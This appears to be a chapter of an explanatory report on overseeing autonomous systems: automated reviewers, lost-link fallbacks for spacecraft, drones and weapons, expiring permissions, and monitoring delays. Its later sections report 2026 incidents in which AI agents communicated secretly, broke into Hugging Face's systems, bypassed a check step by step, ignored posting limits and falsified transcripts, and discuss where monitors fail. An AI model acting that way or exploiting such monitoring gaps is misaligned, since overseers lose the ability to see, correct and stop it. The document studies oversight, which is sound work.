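A common reply is that another AI model can read most of the requests so that people don't have to. In Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code, for example, a separate model checks each risky action before it runs and blocks those that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for.

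In Anthropic's tests, the complete system wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The 17% is based on only about 50 cases, so the true rate could be roughly 10% to 30%. An automated reviewer like this is clearly better than no review. Whether it is better than a human reviewer depends on the person, since a user who approves everything misses every case.

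Suppose an organisation's agents take 10,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and its automated reviewer has the error rates that Anthropic measured. The reviewer would raise about 40 false alarms and eight genuine ones a day, so a person would have about 48 alerts to read instead of 10,000 actions. On average, 1.7 harmful actions a day would go unnoticed.

Software review also saves a lot of money, but human time still accounts for much of the remaining cost. Suppose it costs 50 cents for a person to review one action and one cent for software to do it. Having people review everything would cost $5,000 a day. The software costs $100, and if each alert takes a person five minutes at the same hourly rate, the 48 alerts add $120. Human time is then more than half of the total, although people see fewer than one action in 200. Cheaper models would reduce only the software cost. Shavit and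 colleagues warned that a monitor running on the same large model as the agent may double the cost of running the agent, so it could cost far more than one cent per action.

The alerts also bring back the old problem on a smaller scale. Five out of six are false, so the reader has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. If the organisation runs ten times as many agents, the alerts take 40 hours a day to read, a full day's work for five people.

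A second automated reviewer helps catch missed actions only if its mistakes differ from the first one's. If each reviewer misses 17% and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same action only about 3% of the time. But two copies of one model, or two models with similar training, are likely to miss the same things. In the worst case, the second reviewer misses everything the first one missed, and the rate stays at 17%. Correlated failures overwhelmed Waymo's staff for much the same reason, since they too relied on failures happening separately.

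Bainbridge had already asked who would notice when an automatic alarm stopped working properly. One way to notice is to check a random sample of the actions that the software lets through, but this is slow when harm is rare. In the example, a person who checks 1% of these actions reads about 100 a day and finds a harmful one about every two months. Planted test cases work faster. A hundred of them would reveal a 17% miss rate in a day, but only for the kinds of harm that the testers thought of.

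Alerts can also arrive all at once. If a faulty update makes a thousand agents misbehave in the same way, the automated reviewer may detect every case and still leave its human readers with a queue like Waymo's. An organisation can prepare by setting a limit on unread alerts and pausing the agents when the queue exceeds it. Pausing an agent that is editing documents does little harm, but a car halfway across an intersection needs a safer fallback than stopping where it is.

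## What a remote machine should do when it cannot report

An overseer can pause an agent only if a message can reach it. When the link fails, the agent has to rely on instructions it already has. Reporting requirements should therefore also specify what the agent must do when it cannot report.

### Stop, return, continue or decide alone

| Instruction | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A Mars rover parks and waits for new commands. | Stopping may be dangerous in itself or leave a job half finished. |
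| Return | A small drone flies back to where it took off. | The machine may not know where it is, or something may be in the way. |
| Continue the last approved task | A survey vehicle finishes mapping its patch of seabed. | The approval may be out of date. |
| Take wider authority | A space probe diagnoses and repairs its own fault. | Nobody can correct a bad decision. |

A rover on Mars can stop almost anywhere because nothing will run into it. As long as it has power and warmth, its controllers can take days to work out what went wrong. An aeroplane would crash if it stopped in mid-air, and a drone with four rotors can hover only until its battery runs out. The undersea vehicle with the rusted nut could let go, drop a weight and float to the surface, which is a good plan unless it is under ice. A stopped car may be safe for its passengers but still block an ambulance, as Waymo's taxis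 did in San Francisco.

A good fallback is a state that harms nobody and that the machine can maintain without help for longer than the link is likely to be down. An aircraft cannot maintain such a state in flight, so its designers have to give it enough authority to reach one, usually by landing. Some machines therefore need a certain amount of independence.

Designers can also combine the instructions. A drone might continue for 30 seconds in case the link comes back, circle for five minutes, fly home if there is still no signal, and land early if its battery runs low.

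### Command-loss timers and safe mode

Spacecraft engineers have long experience with this problem, because a probe may lose contact when no one can repair it. Many probes carry a *command-loss timer*. The details vary, but it generally works like this:

1. A clock on board counts down from a set value, and commands from Earth reset it.
2. If the clock reaches zero, the spacecraft treats the silence as a sign that a fault on board is blocking commands.
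3. It tries likely remedies, such as restarting its computer or switching to a spare receiver.
4. It may also enter *safe mode*, a predictable, low-power condition in which it stops its scientific work, keeps its temperature within limits and waits.
5. Engineers on Earth diagnose the fault and command the spacecraft back to normal operation.

The timer works even if the controllers don't know that anything is wrong. But it also runs out when the receiver is working and controllers have sent nothing. In April 1978, controllers sent NASA's Voyager 2 no commands for about a week, and the probe needlessly switched from a working receiver to a faulty spare. It later switched back, but the main receiver soon failed for good. When the timer ran out again a week later, the probe returned to the spare. This switch saved the mission, because engineers learned to work around the spare's fault.

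A timer contributed to a worse outcome on STEREO-B, one of a pair of spacecraft that NASA launched in 2006 to watch the Sun. Each had a timer that restarted the spacecraft after three days without a command. Their orbits would later take them behind the Sun, where no signal could reach them for months. No fault would cause this silence, but the timer was part of the hardware and the engineers could not change it, so each spacecraft would restart about 30 times in a little over three months. NASA (2015) notes in its slides on the mission that STEREO was not designed for this.

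The team decided to rehearse the passage. STEREO-A passed its test in July 2014. The test of STEREO-B began on 27 September, according to the project's account on SpaceRef, a space news site. Controllers put the spacecraft into the safe mode planned for the passage and then deliberately sent it nothing for three days.

The timer restarted STEREO-B on 1 October, as planned. Its signal came back weak and soon faded. The little data that arrived suggested that a failed rotation sensor was giving false readings. The spacecraft had probably set itself spinning by trying to correct a rotation that didn't exist. NASA regained contact on 21 August 2016, almost two years later, but lost it again within weeks and stopped trying in 2018.

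The sensor was old and might have failed anyway, so the timer was not necessarily the root cause. Still, equipment may fail to start correctly after any restart, and a needless restart takes that risk for no benefit. A timer that controllers could lengthen before a planned silence would have avoided the needless restart, but faulty software or a mistaken command could also lengthen such a timer or turn it off.

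### When a drone loses its link

An aircraft that loses its link still shares the sky with others, so aviation authorities want its behaviour to be predictable above all. European Union rules require several classes of small drone to have a reliable, predictable way of recovering a lost link or ending the flight in a way that reduces the risk to others. American rules for small drones instead require the pilot to make sure that the drone will pose no undue hazard if control fails for any reason.

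Larger drones that fly among other aircraft follow a lost-link procedure that the operator programs before take-off. The procedure may send the drone along a set route to a point where it circles while the pilot tries to reconnect, and then to a landing site. In the United States, the drone can also transmit the code 7400, which shows controllers that its pilot has lost the link. The Federal Aviation Administration's handbook tells controllers to look up the programmed procedure and coordinate traffic so that the drone can carry it out. Other aircraft have to make room for the drone because it can't follow new instructions.

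A drone that cannot report should follow a simple, preprogrammed route. If it analysed the weather and chose its own landing site, it might sometimes find a better one, but controllers would not know which other aircraft to move out of its way. The programmed route serves as the operator's advance report of where the drone will go, and it stays useful as long as the drone follows it.

Returning home can also fail. A drone that navigates by satellite can't find its way back if the interference that cut its link also blocks the satellite signals. A drone that took off from a boat may return to open water because the boat has moved.

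### How long should it wait?

Most lost links come back by themselves, so a machine that stops at the first missed message will stop too often. Suppose outages last two hours on average and follow an *exponential distribution*, which means that the link is equally likely to return in the next minute however long it has already been down. The share of outages that last longer than a timer of t hours is then

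e^(−t/2).

In each of these outages the machine stops even though the link would have come back.

| Timer | Outages with a needless stop | Average unsupervised work per outage | Longest unsupervised work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 61% | 0.8 hours | 1 hour |
| 2 hours | 37% | 1.3 hours | 2 hours |
| 4 hours | 14% | 1.7 hours | 4 hours |
| 6 hours | 5% | 1.9 hours | 6 hours |
| 12 hours | 0.2% | 2.0 hours | 12 hours |

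Raising the limit from two hours to six prevents most of the needless stops and adds only about 38 minutes of unsupervised work to the average outage. But it triples the longest time a machine that has gone wrong can keep running unobserved.

The table doesn't show which timer is best. Like Friday, the office agent waiting for its user's reply, the machine should wait only while the gain from waiting exceeds the harm. If a needless stop loses s points, then with two-hour outages the chance that the link returns and avoids the stop is worth s/2 points an hour throughout the outage. If the hourly harm from unsupervised work is also constant, the machine should either stop immediately or wait until the link returns, and no timer in between is better than both.

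A timer makes sense if the danger grows during the outage, perhaps because the machine builds on its own mistakes or its instructions become outdated. Suppose that t hours into the outage, harm is accumulating at t points an hour, and that a needless stop loses s points. The best timer is then s/2 hours, which is two hours if a needless stop loses 4 points and six hours if it loses 12.

A timer also makes sense if the length of the silence is evidence of its cause. Suppose 90% of outages are glitches lasting ten minutes on average, and the other 10% are broken radios that never recover. After an hour of silence, the chance that the radio is broken has risen from 10% to about 98%, so waiting longer would achieve almost nothing. Engineers choosing a timer therefore need records of how long individual outages lasted, because an average alone can't distinguish these cases.

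### American policy on weapons that lose contact

A needless stop usually wastes time or money, but if a weapon stops needlessly, its side may lose a battle. If the weapon continues, it may kill someone no commander chose to attack. The American military's main rules on the subject are in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012.

The 2012 version of the directive explicitly covered lost links for *semi-autonomous* weapons, which attack only targets that a human operator has selected. If such a weapon was on an uncrewed vehicle and its communications failed or deteriorated, the Department of Defense required that it not select and attack new targets by itself. It could continue with targets that an authorised person had already selected. FAS, an American science policy group, reported that the directive also listed jamming and spoofing (sending false signals) among the possible causes of unintended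 attacks.

The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), no longer has the rule on lost communications in its policy section. The closest equivalent says that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that commanders intend or, if they can't, end it or get further input from an operator. A weapon that reaches one of these limits while the link is down can't get that input, so it must end the attack. But losing the link doesn't itself count as reaching a limit unless the commander has made it one.

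Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original directive, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the limit on area is new. He concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geographic area.

The 2023 version also clarifies that a weapon with any autonomous mode counts as autonomous for review. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when it loses contact would therefore normally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. This is weaker than the old design rule, because officials can approve such a drone, but it prevents a manufacturer from adding the feature unnoticed.

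Some defensive weapons are exempt from this review if an operator supervises them and they attack only equipment, such as incoming missiles. Scharre notes that the old exemption required operators to be with the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand. The new one allows them to supervise it over a network, so if the link is lost, they can no longer see what the weapon is doing or stop it.

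The rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the order to 5 June 2026, so the update was due by 3 September. The department, now also called the Department of War, doesn't appear to have published a new version by early October, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force.

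The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can do either while the link is lost. A strict reading of the definition would therefore rule out any weapon that keeps fighting out of contact, while a looser reading would allow such a weapon if its commanders could monitor and correct it most of the time. The updated directive would be the natural place to settle which reading applies.

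Official statements leave the extent of human involvement unclear. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine that the military revised in April 2026. The doctrine envisages AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always "in the loop" for critical operational decisions. That may describe current practice, but Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that American policy does not require it.

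### Jamming in Ukraine and silence under the sea

The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers by watching video from its camera. Both the video and the steering commands travel by radio, which a jammer can block. The link is most likely to fail near the end of the flight, because jammers are often near what they protect and the drone drops behind buildings or hills as it descends. A drone that stopped or turned back whenever it lost the link would rarely reach a defended target.

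Heavy jamming in the war in Ukraine has led drone makers on both sides to look for ways around it. One is a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. A radio jammer can't interrupt it and the pilot stays in control, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Another is software that follows a target after the pilot has marked it on the screen, so the drone can finish the attack if the picture disappears. The drone is then continuing its last approved task, and a person has still chosen the target. Software that recognises vehicles or buildings can also search for a target by itself, which gives the machine much wider authority for a fairly small technical change.

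A Russian drone may have worked this way on 6 July 2026, when it killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), operators decided to send the drone to the station, and its software then chose a specific target, believed to be the propane tanks. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer and what appeared to be image-recognition software in the wreckage. This helps show what the drone could do, but it is weaker evidence of what its operators could see or whether they could still have called it off.

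Undersea vehicles may go silent on purpose. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a submerged vehicle has to send reports by sound or come up and raise an antenna. An enemy can locate the vehicle by its sound or detect the antenna with radar. If a military vehicle had to surface after every six hours of silence, it would expose itself up to four times a day. Its overseers have to accept that they can't tell whether it is silent on purpose or has sunk until the next planned contact.

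Navies have dealt with this for crewed submarines by giving orders in advance. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling the commanders of nuclear-armed submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letter widens the commander's authority in one situation, but a human on board still has to judge whether that situation has arisen. An uncrewed vehicle would need software to make that judgement.

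### Should a weapon need a link to attack?

Those who favour onboard targeting argue that if a drone must give up whenever it loses contact, an enemy with a strong enough jammer can defeat it. The Aerospace Corporation, an American research organisation for space programmes, similarly warns that an attacker who understands how a satellite responds to faults could use that response to make it vulnerable. Any predictable fallback carries some of this risk, including the procedures drones follow to keep civilian air traffic safe.

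Those who oppose it argue that without the requirement, a machine can decide to kill without a person involved. Robin Geiss, who directs the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warned in October 2026 that AI was on track to crowd out human decisions in warfare. He also said that opaque systems raise the risk of error and unintended escalation, according to dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*. Jamming would make this worse, because it lets the enemy choose when to cut the human off.

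Both arguments are sound, but the first proves less than its supporters often need. It shows that a weapon should be able to fly and navigate without a link, and it gives a reason to let the weapon finish an attack on a target that a person has marked. It doesn't show that the weapon should pick new targets, unless giving up attacks on them would be worse than the software's mistakes.

The time between the human decision and the strike also matters. Suppose civilians come to a place about once every five hours, at random. If the drone loses contact 20 seconds before impact, the chance that someone has arrived since the pilot last looked is about 0.1%. If it circles for two hours looking for a suitable target, the chance is 33%. Limiting that time preserves much of the value of human judgement even when an enemy cuts the link, although the pilot can still be wrong about the target.

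Governments have not yet agreed on limits on lethal autonomous weapons. Outlook India reports that in September 2026 states agreed on basic elements for defining these weapons, and that a conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November will consider the next steps.

### Permissions that expire

Overseers of AI agents on ordinary computers can use a similar timer. They can grant an agent access to a database for 15 minutes at a time, and the access ends unless someone renews it. Computer scientists call this kind of permission a *lease*.

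The overseer can stop the agent without reaching it, by not renewing its lease. A stop command has to arrive and the agent's software has to obey it, but an unrenewed lease runs out even if the network has failed. However, an agent whose lease has just been renewed can work for up to 15 more minutes. If it requests renewal every five minutes, one or two lost messages won't interrupt its work.

This works only if something other than the agent enforces the lease. The database should reject expired permissions, using a clock the agent can't change, and the agent must not be able to renew its own access. The lease also has to cover everything the agent has created or started. Otherwise, a second account or a program on another server could stay active after the original permission expires.

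An agent needs a safe place to stop, just as a drone does. Suppose an agent's lease expires after it has moved 300 of 500 customer records from one database to another, leaving both incomplete. The designers could make the transfer all-or-nothing, so that an interruption restores the original state, or give a separate program permission to clean up.

Renewal also has to depend on some judgement about the agent. If a script renews the lease whenever the agent requests it, the lease protects against a broken network but not against a misbehaving agent. People can't carefully review thousands of renewals an hour, so an automated monitor would have to handle most of them, and it would renew the lease of any misbehaving agent it failed to detect.

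The renewal service is a weak point too. If it fails, every agent that depends on it stops within minutes, and an attacker who blocks it has the same power as someone with a jammer. Backup servers reduce this risk, as do longer leases where mistakes develop slowly enough to allow them. Like monitoring, a lease can't restrain a downloaded model, because whoever downloaded it controls both the clock and the program that checks it.

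## Does monitoring inform overseers in time to act?

An overseer who stops an agent, whether by command or by letting its lease run out, must first have noticed that something is wrong. The agent carries on until then, and also while people decide what to do and while the stop takes effect. If it does harm at a steady rate, the total is

harm before correction = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop).

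Suppose an autonomous purchasing agent wastes $100 a minute. If its overseers take 20 minutes to notice, 30 to decide what to do and 10 to stop it, the company loses $6,000. Cutting a minute from any stage saves $100, but a faster alarm shortens only the first stage. A company that pays for one may still lose most of the money while its staff discuss what the alarm means.

The rate of harm isn't always steady. If it doubles every hour, an agent that runs for six hours does nine times as much harm as one that runs for three. Some harm happens all at once, as when an agent publishes a secret, and a quick response can't undo it. But overseers who are warned early enough before the harm begins can take their time and still prevent it.

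### Knight Capital's unread emails

Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, received warnings of a software error before the market opened on 1 August 2012. According to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, a technician installing new trading software had missed one of eight servers, which still held old, defective code. An internal system began emailing staff about the error at 8:01 a.m. and had sent 97 messages by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

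After the opening, the server kept sending orders to the market for 212 customer orders that it had already filled. This led to 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight eventually lost over $460 million, roughly $10 million for each minute of trading. By that crude average, stopping ten minutes earlier would have saved about $100 million. Acting on the emails at any time in the 89 minutes before the opening could have prevented the whole loss.

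Knight's senior staff noticed the problem early in the 45 minutes, when they saw a large position building up in one account as the market opened. However, their monitoring program didn't display the account's limit, gave no automatic alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, and its engineers looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and the same fault then occurred on those servers.

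The account had a $2 million limit, but crossing it didn't stop the orders. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning. If those positions had grown at a steady pace, the account would have crossed its limit in about a second. An automatic stop linked to the limit could have cut off the orders before anyone looked at a screen. The SEC already required brokers to have automatic controls on their total exposure, and it found that Knight also needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

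### Four incidents from 2026

AI developers took days or months to discover some of their agents' misconduct in 2026. In one case they noticed within minutes.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Notice to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems during faulty tests | From April | By 30 July | Public disclosure on 30 July |
| OpenAI agent on an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Government told on 10 September |
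| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face and the public told by 21 July |
| OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot during training | 20 September | Monitor flagged it within 15 minutes | Public report by 25 September |

The Hugging Face case has the most detailed timeline, which comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) also dates the start of the attack to 11 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The three investigators didn't examine OpenAI's own investigation, so OpenAI's account is the only source for the discovery date of 20 July. The Medicare dates deserve more caution because they are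 reported ones.

OpenAI had signs of trouble long before the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. The leaders who handled the resulting security incident didn't know about the message board or understand what the messages between agents meant. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board. They then restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

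About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Wijk and colleagues. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company's own technical report shows that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The length of the delay depends on whose knowledge is counted. One team had seen the behaviour about six weeks before the attack, but the people who could have stopped the tests learned its significance only afterwards. Knight's emails had also reached the firm but had not led to a decision.

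Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent, but did not know whose agent it was. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and those records helped to explain the attack after it was over.

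On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its systems, and the next day it linked the activity to the intrusion at Hugging Face. This came too late to shorten that intrusion, but it let OpenAI begin stopping agents that had meanwhile gained control of one of its own research clusters.

In the September case, by contrast, the monitor flagged the agent within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing its behaviour three minutes later, and OpenAI ended the run about two and a half hours after that. These times come from an OpenAI report cited in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), an article for METR. Almost 90% of the delay came after the review began, so a faster monitor would have made little difference.

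Handling detected incidents faster also does little to shorten the average delay if other incidents escape the monitor for weeks. For example, a monitor might catch 90% of incidents, which staff end within three hours, while the other 10% continue for 12 weeks, as long as the Australian government waited to hear about the Medicare case. The average delay would then be about eight and a half days, nearly all of it from the missed incidents. Responding in one hour instead of three would shorten the average by less than two hours, while catching 95% of incidents would shorten it by about four days.

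### Reading whole sequences of actions

A monitor that judges one action at a time can miss misconduct that takes several steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example involving a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model got around an automatic check through a series of steps, each of which could look acceptable alone.

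In another case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the model posted them on a public website. Staff quickly took the post down. By then, several participants in a public programming contest had seen the model's method and were using it in their own entries. Nobody was hurt, but OpenAI could not take the information back.

The company paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the agent is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Because the agent is paused before the user decides, a slow decision matters much less. It delays the work but allows no further harm.

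To test the new monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The result is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these and the model didn't necessarily repeat its original behaviour in the replay. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt users less often.

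### Reading the agents' reasoning

Before July, OpenAI used software to read the chain of thought in many of its training runs and most of its internal programming work, but not in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. It now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model with access to tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. For its more powerful Astra models, the requirement covers all use with tools.

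OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have been early enough to prevent the intrusion if someone had acted on the alert. But OpenAI had used its investigation to make the monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A monitor tuned on one incident will probably do worse on the next, which may look different.

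The company also changed how it responds to the most severe alerts. Staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At Knight, the system kept trading while staff were uncertain. In the September case, the run continued for much longer than 30 minutes after a person started reviewing it. The new rule should have ended that run about two hours sooner if OpenAI classed the alert as severe, which it may not have. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down agents in severe cases without waiting for a person.

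All of this depends on models writing reasoning that a monitor can follow. OpenAI has reportedly found GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September, harder to monitor this way than its earlier models. If that trend continues, monitoring agents' reasoning will become less reliable as agents become more capable, and companies will have to rely more on records of what agents do.

Agents may also tamper with the records that monitoring relies on. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the July incident had researched how to falsify or delete their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed that the program scoring their tests would read the transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. Monitoring loses its advantage over an agent's own reports if the agent can edit the record. Rein therefore argues that companies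 should protect the systems that record and display agents' behaviour as carefully as any other critical security system.

Some activity never reaches a monitor. In October, METR estimated that about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its more capable models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. At that coverage, a monitor that detected 95% of the misconduct in the traffic it checked would catch 71% to 89% of all misconduct. The share would be lower if misconduct were more common in unmonitored traffic, for example because agents looked for places that weren't monitored.

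Monitoring can also warn developers while they are still training a model. According to *How we measure alignment*, online by early December 2026, OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misconduct during training and uses the results in deciding whether to continue or change a run. OpenAI's review after the July incident found that forbidden communication between agents became more frequent over a training run that contributed to the main model involved. If someone had been tracking this at the time, OpenAI could have intervened before the model attempted the July tests.

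### When the law requires a report

Several laws set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the most capable models since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, which must also keep logs.

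| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay", which a voluntary code of practice interprets as 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Normally 15 days at most, 10 days after a death, and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

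The deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident or establishes that one took place, so they can shorten the delay between discovery and notice but not the delay before discovery. If OpenAI learned of the Medicare incident in August, a 72-hour duty to inform the Australian government would have brought the notice forward by at least a week, but it would not have shortened the six weeks or more between the incident and its discovery. Such a deadline may even give a careless developer a small reason not to search thoroughly for incidents.

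These laws also cover a narrow range of incidents. California's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. It includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not qualify. The reports go to public authorities, so a company whose systems an agent has entered may have to rely on other laws or the developer's goodwill to find out.

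### The incidents nobody has found

Published incidents include only misconduct that somebody noticed, so nobody can calculate from them what share of misconduct monitoring catches. Rein observes that current agents still seem fairly bad at hiding misconduct and that the recent cases left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning, but an agent that hid its misconduct well would not appear among those cases. A rise in published incidents could mean either that agents are behaving worse or that monitors are getting better.

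The published delays are probably underestimates as well, because a list drawn up at the beginning of December can't include an October incident that takes 12 weeks to discover.

A second, independent search can help estimate how many incidents the first one missed, a method biologists use to count fish. Say a company's monitor finds 20 incidents in a set of transcripts, and outside readers find 15, including 10 that the monitor also found. The outside readers found half of the monitor's 20, so they probably found about half of all the incidents, which puts the total at around 30. Together the two searches found 25, so about five remain undiscovered. The true total is higher if both searches rely on similar AI models that overlook the same incidents.

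On 14 October 2026, METR proposed that outside assessors read transcripts of agents' work inside AI companies. For independent experiments, it wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR had earlier called for independent investigations into whether particular training runs had caused an agent's misconduct. The Decoder reports that METR acknowledged a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggested narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner.

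The August investigation gives some idea of what outsiders can do. Wijk and colleagues first arrived at OpenAI on 29 July, 16 days after the attack ended, and spent six days there over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Human reviewers inside a company also have more material than they can easily read. The investigators' data was missing a small part of the relevant activity. They were not paid, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, and could remove confidential information from their report.

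Anthropic gave a METR team much wider access the day after METR's proposal, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). Six researchers received company computers, office space and the internal tools Anthropic's own risk assessors use, according to *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (Infobae, 2026). They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories. METR may then state publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

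OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment, but the agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November with METR and three other research organisations have narrower terms. Apollo Research, for example, will work inside OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information on technical, security or commercial grounds and will choose which staff the assessors may speak to. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that such an assessment isn't independent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is more favourable; he welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the agreements may well satisfy the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September, but not Altman's promise.

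The restrictions matter because an assessor has to know about an agent before checking whether anyone monitors it. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, a post on Apollo's plans, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that outsiders test several claims, including that a company's monitors cover every internal use of agents, that they would detect a rogue agent, that they can be trusted, and that the company would disclose what it found. They deliberately leave out sandboxes and other means of containing an agent, so a company could pass every test and still take too long to stop an agent it had detected.
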